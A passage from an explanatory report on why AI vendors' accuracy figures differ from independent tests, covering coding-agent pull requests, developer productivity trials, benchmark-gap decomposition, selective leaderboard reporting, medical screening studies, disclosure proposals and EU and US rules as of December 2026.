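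The maintainers' decisions had little to do with the content of these changes. They were no more likely to accept a change when the agent had included tests. Acceptance rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent requests that the project had previously merged. A buyer who uses merge rates to judge code quality would therefore be partly measuring how willing those projects were to accept agents' work.

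### What happens after the merge

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days. The full dataset had 33,596 requests from agents and 4,027 from people. Later changes reversed 11.5% of the merged requests from people, 6.1% of those from Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

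These rates depend on a rough method. For each request, Kraishan's program took the file that had changed most and looked for later changes to it whose description suggested a reversal. The program misses rewrites that aren't described as reversals, and it could count the reversal of someone else's change to the same file. The comparison with people is also limited, because the human requests came from 810 projects and fewer than a third of the agents' requests were in those projects. Codex's low reversal rate could be partly due to working on files that changed less often. The low rate is still evidence that Codex's high merge rate isn't simply due to careless merging, which should lead to more reversals.

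To measure rework, Kraishan counted later changes to the same file for every 100 lines in the original pull request. Claude Code's median was 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this tenfold difference comes from dividing by length, because Claude Code's median request was 495 lines long and the median human request was 52. Without that division, Claude Code's files needed only slightly fewer later changes. None of the five agents created measurably more rework per line than people did.

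The security results come from 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A program searched the added code for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written directly into the code. It found at least one in 2.9% of agents' requests and 4.6% of humans' requests. The odds of a suspicious pattern were 0.63 times as high for agents as for humans (95% interval 0.47 to 0.85). Passwords written into the code and commands that run text as code accounted for most of the difference.

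Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit these patterns, so 0.63 is not a ratio of confirmed security faults. The search also misses faults that depend on context, such as a missing check on who may see a file. An early version of one search rule matched so many harmless lines that it inflated its category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The average also combines products with different rates, and 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained a suspicious pattern. Its requests were much longer, which gives a pattern more places to appear, and the differences between all the agents and people were negligible per line of code.

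Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from humans. They similarly found that the agents' code was about as likely to introduce a bug, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. In both studies people chose which tasks to give the agents. If they kept the difficult ones for themselves, the agents could be less skilled than people and still introduce bugs at the same rate.

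### Two trials with opposite results

A randomised trial deals with the problem of who gets which task by letting chance decide when developers may use AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known vendor trial, GitHub's test of Copilot. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub and one for its parent company, Microsoft. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave a random 45 access to Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed.

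Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161 minutes, a reduction of 55.8%. The confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the trial is good evidence of a benefit on this task but not a precise estimate of its size. The server only had to pass 12 tests, which the programmers could see, and the programmers earned more for finishing sooner. The researchers did not assess the quality of the code, and they cautioned that results might differ for large collaborative projects.

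METR ran a trial much closer to ordinary work, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The two results are compatible. A freelancer starting a small program has a lot of standard code to write, and Copilot could suggest much of it. METR's developers already knew their projects well and had less to gain from suggestions. In GitHub's trial, too, the less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. The 55.8% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how much time an experienced team would save on a mature project.

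Other trials have found gains between these extremes. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial in a large company, found that developers worked about 21% faster with AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company ran with 4,867 of their own developers. Those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Microsoft sells such an assistant, but this result is more relevant to a buyer than the web-server test because the developers were doing their normal jobs.

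### Developers who will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks but no longer trusted the trial's design to measure the effect (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one set task | 55.8% less | 21% to 89% less |
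| METR, early 2025 | 16, tasks in their own projects | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not establish that AI saved any time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

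This effect can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, five of them would take 1.9 hours each and the other five half an hour each. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 12, a saving of 40%. But if the developer submits only the first five to the trial because the others would be too tedious by hand, the measured saving will be 5%.

Nobody knows how large the missing gains are. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data. These assumptions deliberately favoured AI, but the estimate still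 relied on tasks that developers had been willing to submit.

Timing was also a problem. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The quality of the final work sometimes differed too, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

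Methods that avoid these problems have other weaknesses. METR (2026) also had a language model estimate, from 5,305 records of its technical staff's work with Claude Code, how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-up for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher regarded this as a soft upper limit and the true gain in productivity as substantially lower. People may use AI for tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand, so some of the hours counted as saved would never have been spent.

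Developers' own estimates are no more reliable. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR had measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, though it studied different people and measured time rather than value. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Self-reports can also be too low. In GitHub's trial, the programmers guessed that Copilot had saved or would have saved them 35%, well below the measured figure.

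### More code, but fewer extra releases

Two large studies from 2026 compare developers or companies before and after they adopt AI, so no one has to give it up for the research. Because adoption isn't randomly assigned, the measured effect of AI may include work that people would have done anyway, for example if they adopt an agent just as they start an ambitious project.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including Microsoft's records of who used which tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases,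 the versions of a program that people can install. A vendor could accurately advertise the 180% figure to a company that cares mainly about releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers also found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

Some of the missing output is held up in code review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

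The extra revisions could mean that agents' code contained more errors, or that developers checked their work less before asking a colleague to review it. Using an agent does not always lead to extra revisions. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Claude Code's pull requests needed about as much revision as human ones, and most pull requests in both groups were merged exactly as first submitted.

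## Which evaluation choices produce the gap

As far as anyone has established, the vendors' figures in these seven cases were accurate for the tests the vendors had run, and no independent tester showed that a vendor had made up its figures. The independent testers got different figures because the inputs, the counting rules or the software had changed. When both sides publish enough detail, simple arithmetic can separate some of these causes.

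### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose a developer tests a speech recogniser on mostly clean recordings, while an auditor tests it on recordings from ordinary use, half of which are noisy. The recogniser also does somewhat worse on the auditor's clean recordings than on the developer's clean ones, and the same is true of the noisy recordings, perhaps because people speak less clearly in the auditor's set.

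| | Share of benchmark | Errors on benchmark | Share in the field | Errors in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 4% | 50% | 5% |
| Noisy | 10% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| All recordings | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 15.5% |

The recogniser's error rate was 5.6% on the benchmark and 15.5% in the audit, a gap of 9.9 percentage points. If it had kept its benchmark error rate for each kind, its overall error rate on the auditor's half-and-half mix would have been 12%. The change of mix therefore accounts for 6.4 points of the gap, and worse results within each kind account for the other 3.5.

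The same method works for any number of kinds of input. For each kind, let p be its share of the benchmark and b the error rate there, and let q be its share in the field and f the error rate there. The gap is Σqf − Σpb. Subtracting and adding Σqb, which is the 12% in the example, gives:

gap = Σ(q − p)b + Σq(f − b)

Here Σ(q − p)b is the effect of a different mix of inputs, and Σq(f − b) is the effect of different results on the same kinds of input.

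The split depends on the order of the steps. Applying the field error rates to the benchmark's mix first gives 7.1%, so worse results would account for 1.5 points and the mix for 8.4. This order moves two points from worse results to the mix because noisy recordings became both more common and harder. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) links such splits to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to explain differences between groups, such as differences in pay.

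Either part can be negative because some changes reduce errors, as *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out. For example, Aidoc's bleed detector raised proportionately fewer false alarms in Stockholm than in its clearance test.

A benchmark may also lack examples of some kind of input, which leaves b unknown. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids this problem by comparing error rates only on inputs that both datasets share, and it attributes the rest of the gap to the change in inputs.

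The formula also assumes that both sides count the same things as errors. If only the auditor's scoring program counted contractions as errors, the recogniser would score worse in the audit even if it had performed equally well. The only way to detect such a mismatch is to score one side's data by the other side's rule. For instance, scoring the London eye-screening results by a rule close to the American one removed most of the difference between the weakest systems in the two studies.

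### Ten choices in seven cases

The table gives an example of each choice making AI look better or worse, whether the vendor or an independent tester made it.

| Choice | Made AI look better | Made AI look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and excluding inputs | Translation: half the "Chinese" sentences began as English | Brain bleeds: probably too few plainly normal scans |
| Scoring rule | SWE-bench: tests ignore the quality of the code | SWE-bench: tests require names the task never gave |
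| Scoring unit | AI scribes: errors per sentence, not per note | Translation: one bad error fails a whole section |
| Averaging | Speech recognition: invented sentences barely change the word error rate | AI scribes: one poor set-up raises the average for all |
| Reference standard | Brain bleeds: nobody counted bleeds that all readers missed | Eye screening: hospital graders' mistakes count against the software |
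| Operating threshold | Brain bleeds: a low threshold raises sensitivity | Brain bleeds: the same threshold adds false alarms |
| Software version | Translation: a research system, not the public app | AI scribes: products from 2024, reported in 2026 |
| Contamination | SWE-bench: models reproduced the human fixes | No example |
| Selective reporting or participation | Eye screening: vendors with doubts stayed out | Coding assistants: developers held back tasks they wanted to do with AI |
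| Testing without the user | Brain bleeds: time savings assume an instant response to alerts | AI scribes: evaluators score drafts before doctors correct them |

### Choosing inputs and averaging over them

Excluding difficult inputs usually raises a score, and the effect can be large even when every remaining input is fair. ImageNet is a benchmark in which software names the object in a photograph. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for it by following the original procedure. They took photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to pick out those that showed a given object.

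Several test sets came from the same pool of photographs, and all were correctly labelled. Models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the set contained the photographs that workers had picked most often. They scored 11.8 points lower when the photographs were matched to the original ones by how often workers picked them. The selection rule alone therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the range across nearly all the neural networks in the study.

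Few benchmark developers take a random sample of the inputs they want to draw conclusions about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam does not predict how well the model handles awkward numbers.

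Even a benchmark with the right mix of inputs can mislead people whose own inputs are unlike the average. The 5.6% error rate in the worked example is an average that includes a 20% rate on noisy recordings. Someone in a noisy workshop would experience the 20% rate all day, while someone in a quiet office would see fewer errors than the average suggests. It can be hard to predict which groups will be affected. Lin and colleagues report that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, so equal results on studio recordings would not guarantee equal results on calls.

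Averages also count minor and dangerous errors equally, so Whisper could have a good word error rate and still fabricate sentences.

### Counting errors

Benchmarks often score an outcome that is easier to check than the one people care about. SWE-bench, for example, uses automated tests instead of maintainers' judgement. In METR's study, this raised scores by about 24 points, though unfair tests can also lower them.

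As with the AI scribes' notes, vendors can make a product sound safer by reporting errors per sentence instead of per document. But the per-sentence rate can be the right measure for someone who wants to know how much correcting to expect.

The choice of reference standard can change a result even more. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers the screening programme found at the time, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers diagnosed over roughly the next three years, either between screenings or at the next one.

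The software, images and threshold were the same for both figures. The software caught about nine in ten of the 876 cancers that the programme had found, but only a quarter of the 1,125 that came to light later. The 91% figure counts only the first group, so it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed. The 54% figure counts both groups, probably including some cancers that nobody could have seen yet. The first human reader caught only 43.7% of the combined total. If a buyer saw one vendor report 91% and another 54%, the difference might come from which cancers each vendor counted.

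Answer keys for language models contain mistakes too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% for nine widely used benchmarks. However, its chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid, so the share among all questions is probably lower.

Operating thresholds can go out of date, as also happened with Google's breast-screening software. Kelly and colleagues set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, then ran the software at 12 London sites in 2023 without affecting anyone's care. At the two screening services involved, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

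The software was still just as good at giving cancers higher scores than healthy breasts. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.98 in both periods. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A shift in the opposite direction would have caused missed cancers, which staff would have found much harder to notice than false alarms.

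### Choosing the software and the results to publish

A company may benchmark a different version of its software from the one it releases. The Microsoft translation system described as reaching "parity" scored 13 points higher than the company's public translator. Meta was accused of doing this with its Llama 4 language models in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI, Meta disputed claims that it had used specialised versions to improve its ranking and that it might have trained on test data. An audit of an old version can also make the current product look worse than it is.

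Publishing only the best results raises scores even if every published number is genuine. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4.

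If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the advantage from choosing the best one is genuine, provided the company releases that version. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they disclose this and also ran their own test of the effect of submitting several versions.

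In another experiment, they raised the share of a model's training data that came from the website from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies with more access to users' questions could therefore gain an advantage on the leaderboard without improving as much elsewhere.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against widespread gaming of benchmarks. It compares models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that leading developers have publicly reported and ten that they have not. If developers were tuning models to the reported benchmarks or hiding bad results, models should look better on those nine. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

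Contamination raises scores more directly than repeatedly using one test to choose among models. Recht and colleagues found no sign that such reuse had made ImageNet scores misleading, although many researchers had expected it to. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas models tuned to the peculiarities of the old test should have gained less on the new one. This reassuring result does not extend to SWE-bench, because models could reproduce some of its answers.

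### Testing the software with its user

Some of the largest gaps appear when people start using the software. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned people to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

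The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without chatbots did better. Some users left out important symptoms, and others ignored a correct suggestion. When language models played the patients instead, their scores were higher than those of the human participants and only weakly predicted them.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split this gap into steps:

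| What the researchers changed | Accuracy after the change | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the full description, written by doctors | 95% | |
| The patient writes the question | 83% | 12 |
| The patient and chatbot have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

A more realistic benchmark could reveal the first 31 points of the gap, but revealing the last 30 requires an experiment with people. As in the speech example, the split of those 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order in which the researchers took the two steps. The chatbots tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are much less capable than current ones, which may be better at asking users about symptoms they left out.

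Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that bought the model for its doctors because of the 92% score, and got similar results, would have gained only two percentage points.

AI-supported breast screening in Sweden had a much better outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

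Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure. Sánchez notes that the reading workload was also 44% lower with AI.

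The Swedish researchers did not count cancers found at the next screening as missed, so their 80.5% is not comparable with the 54.1% for Google's software. But both groups in the trial had the same reference standard, so the comparison between them is fair. The researchers also measured radiologists and software working together in a real screening programme, so nobody has to guess how radiologists will respond to the software.

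The software may have helped because it had a narrow task and nobody had to describe symptoms to it. Sánchez finds that AI has generally helped doctors detect things in images but not make open-ended diagnoses, though the evidence on diagnosis comes from that one trial.

The Swedish result also comes from one country and one AI system, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out. The meta-analysis puts the average AUC of breast-screening software at 0.89 but estimates that it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explains the spread, so another country would need to test its chosen product on its own patients.

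### When scores fall but rankings hold

A benchmark can exaggerate how well every system works and still identify the best one. On the matched ImageNet set, the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, but the models finished in almost the same order as before. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each photograph has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference:

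accuracy = Φ(skill − difficulty)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If every photograph has a difficulty of 0, a model with a skill of 1 gets 84% right and a model with a skill of 1.5 gets 93%. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 69% and 84%. Their order stays the same, and the better model loses less accuracy.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. Accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data very closely for several datasets, including satellite images from later years. Tissue slides from a new hospital were an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95% accurate on the new ones. The hospitals stained and scanned their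 slides differently, and models with identical scores evidently depended on those details to very different degrees, so a single accuracy score cannot describe how capable they are.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models with better scores on familiar data can even do worse on new data. This can happen when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. Hospital buyers therefore have less reason than ImageNet researchers to trust a model ranking based on someone else's data.

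Current AI agents also mostly keep their ranking. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could use some cases while they worked, and the researchers scored the finished products on those and on hidden ones. Every model did worse on the hidden cases, by 18 points on average. The gap averaged 10.6 points on tasks where the researchers drew both sets the same way and 23.8 points where they deliberately made the hidden cases different.

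The models' rankings on visible and hidden cases had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the main exception, with a gap of 35 points. It ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the visible ones. In one task, it reconstructed the example machine parts perfectly from drawings but left out important features of similar parts it had not seen. The researchers had rejected tasks that leading models did well on, so the 18-point gap may not apply to easier engineering work.

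### Whether audits favour failures

A vendor could reply that its own figures are typical and the audits are not. Researchers may choose material they expect to cause errors, and a paper about a dangerous failure may be easier to publish than one about a product that works. No study appears to have measured publication bias in audits of AI systems.

Selective publication could considerably exaggerate the gap. Suppose 100 hospitals each test a detector that truly catches 90% of bleeds, and each hospital has 50 patients with a bleed. By chance alone, about 12 hospitals will find that it catches 84% or less. If only those 12 publish, every published result will show a drop of at least six points, even though the detector's true rate is still 90%.

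Chance cannot explain the worst results in Stockholm, though. A detector that truly caught 90% of bleeds would essentially never catch only 61% of 176. Publication bias could still mislead readers if hospitals where a product really does badly are more likely to publish. The Stockholm results would then be correct for Stockholm but a poor guide to other hospitals.

Retests can also contain errors. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the 11.7-point fall on the matched ImageNet set. The earlier team had matched old and new photographs by how often workers picked them, but each rate was an estimate that could come from as few as ten workers. Some new photographs therefore had high rates by luck and were harder than they appeared. After measuring the rates again and correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues attributed most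 of the fall to the way the earlier team built the retest, and 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) remained unexplained.

Collections of failures are a poor guide to how common failure is. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented cases in education, health care and software, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be useful. But a deployment that goes smoothly may never be documented. Suleman and colleagues reviewed six radiology studies that tested software on both familiar and outside data, and found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03. Some falls were much larger, so a typical product may lose little on outside data while a few lose a great deal.

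The best check on independent testers is to look at tests whose researchers committed themselves before seeing the results, and these do not suggest that testers find failure wherever they look. The chatbot study and the Swedish breast-screening trial were both registered in advance, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether AI helped. In the London eye-screening study, vendors had to agree to be named in the published results before they took part, and all eight systems caught nearly all of the most dangerous cases.

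The London study may have been biased in the vendors' favour, since some vendors with doubts withdrew. Ontario's evaluation was less open to bias in either direction because the evaluators checked every approved product. They found problems with all 20.

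## What vendors could be required to disclose

To predict how many errors a product will make, a buyer needs its error rate on each kind of input and a rough idea of how often each kind turns up in their work. Buyers can usually count their own inputs, but they depend on the vendor for the error rates, and advertisements tend to give a single average. Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that vendors should publish a separate result for each type of task, which would let buyers calculate an average for their own work.

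### Reweighting a score

Suppose an insurer wants software to read its post, and two vendors have tested their products on the same documents. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Share of test | Share of insurer's post | Errors, product A | Errors, product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed letters | 80% | 30% | 1% | 3% |
| Scanned forms | 15% | 30% | 4% | 5% |
| Handwritten notes | 5% | 40% | 30% | 12% |
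| Average on the test | | | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Predicted average for the insurer | | | 13.5% | 7.2% |

An insurer that saw only the test averages would choose product A and get nearly twice as many errors as with product B. With the results by category, it could use A for letters and forms and B for handwriting, which would lower the predicted error rate to 6.3%.

Gans shows that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. The predicted error rate is Σqb from the earlier formula, so it corrects for a different mix of inputs but not for worse results on the same kinds of input. For the speech recogniser in the earlier example, it would have been 12%, still below the auditor's 15.5%.

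An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), uses a bridge to explain why users may run into a system's weak spots more often than an average suggests. The system is reliable on tasks close to what it knows (the bridge's pillars) and unreliable midway between them. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span length, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. Gans suggests that this is why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve.

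This model is theoretical, and the bias it describes arises only when a benchmark gives too little weight to the tasks a system finds hard. A benchmark made of unusually hard tasks would make the system look less reliable than it is in use. Still, the model gives a good reason to publish results by category. Users who can see which tasks a system finds hard can avoid using it for them, and so benefit from a system that would be too unreliable to use for everything. This information becomes less useful once a system is good enough to trust on every task.

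### A minimum disclosure

Results by category alone would not explain most of the gaps in the seven cases, so a buyer also needs to know what the vendor tested and how it counted errors. The table rewrites a claim from a vendor's website, that its software "detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with over 96% accuracy in real-world conditions", as a ten-item disclosure. The product and all its figures are invented.

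| Item | What it helps a buyer judge | Invented vendor's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Source and dates of test data | Whether the data resemble the buyer's, and whether the software trained on them | 5,300 consecutive X-rays from two hospitals, January to March 2026; neither hospital supplied training data |
| Exclusions | Whether the vendor left out difficult inputs | 180 X-rays of children, and 120 that the software could not process, nine of which showed a collapsed lung |
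| Share of positives | How many alarms will be true | 200 of the remaining 5,000 X-rays (4%) |
| Scoring rule | Whether two vendors' figures are comparable | One result per X-ray, checked against the agreed reading of two radiologists |
| Operating threshold | The balance of missed cases and false alarms | At the default setting, the software caught 170 of 200 collapsed lungs (85%) and cleared 4,656 of the other 4,800 X-rays (97%) |
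| Software version | Whether the vendor tested the product it sells | Version 3.2, on sale since June 2026 |
| Results by subgroup | Likely performance on the buyer's own mix | Standard X-rays: 110 of 120 caught (92%). Bedside X-rays: 60 of 80 caught (75%) |
| 95% confidence intervals | How much could be luck | Sensitivity 79–89% overall, 85–95% on standard X-rays and 65–83% on bedside ones; specificity 96.5–97.4% |
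| Severe errors | How dangerous the mistakes are | Four of the 30 missed cases needed urgent treatment |
| Field results since release | Whether the test result holds up in use | At three other hospitals in September 2026, the software caught 88 of 110 collapsed lungs (80%; interval 72–86%) |

The original claim was true, since the software was right about 4,826 of the 5,000 X-rays, or 96.5%. But software that never raised an alarm would have been right about 4,800 of them, or 96%. From the longer version, a buyer can work out that only 170 of the 314 alarms (54%) were correct. The buyer can also work out that a ward using mostly bedside X-rays should expect the software to miss about a quarter of collapsed lungs. If the nine cases it couldn't process count as missed, its overall sensitivity falls from 85% to 81%.

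Some of these disclosures would have to change for products that write text. The vendor of an AI scribe has no share of positives to report and usually no operating threshold, but it should report errors per note as well as per sentence, and count invented content separately from omissions. The vendor of a speech recogniser should likewise report fabricated sentences separately from ordinary word errors.

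### The law in December 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start for some systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

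Under the amended *Article 113*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as software for screening job applicants. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

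The duty applies to systems already on the market before it starts only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore sell a product in November 2027, make no significant design changes and never have to declare its accuracy under this rule. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Coding assistants and general translation software would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to them.

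The United States already has a disclosure rule for some clinical software, but the government has proposed abolishing it. The federal health-IT office issued the rule (ONC, 2024), which covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health-record software. Developers must provide detailed information about each tool in what the office calls an AI "model card", a standard summary that typically includes a model's purpose, training data and test results. The rule aims to give clinicians a consistent set of facts for judging whether an algorithm is valid, effective, fair and safe. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

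The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, published its proposed repeal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification requirements and revise seven others, and one of those revisions would remove the model-card duty. It was still a proposal in late August 2026. The duty would end on the day the office publishes a final rule, while some of the other changes would not take effect until January 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

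The FDA has so far only asked about results in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that developers test many AI medical devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals, companies and the public which measures they use once a device is in service, over what period, and what prompts them to investigate a drop in performance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency stated that the document was not draft guidance and proposed no policy change, so it does not require vendors to publish field results.

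### Workado and the 98% claim

Authorities can also use ordinary consumer law to challenge accuracy claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged Workado, whose "AI Content Detector" judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind its product nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, to distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their test result on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and said that it also recognised text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4.

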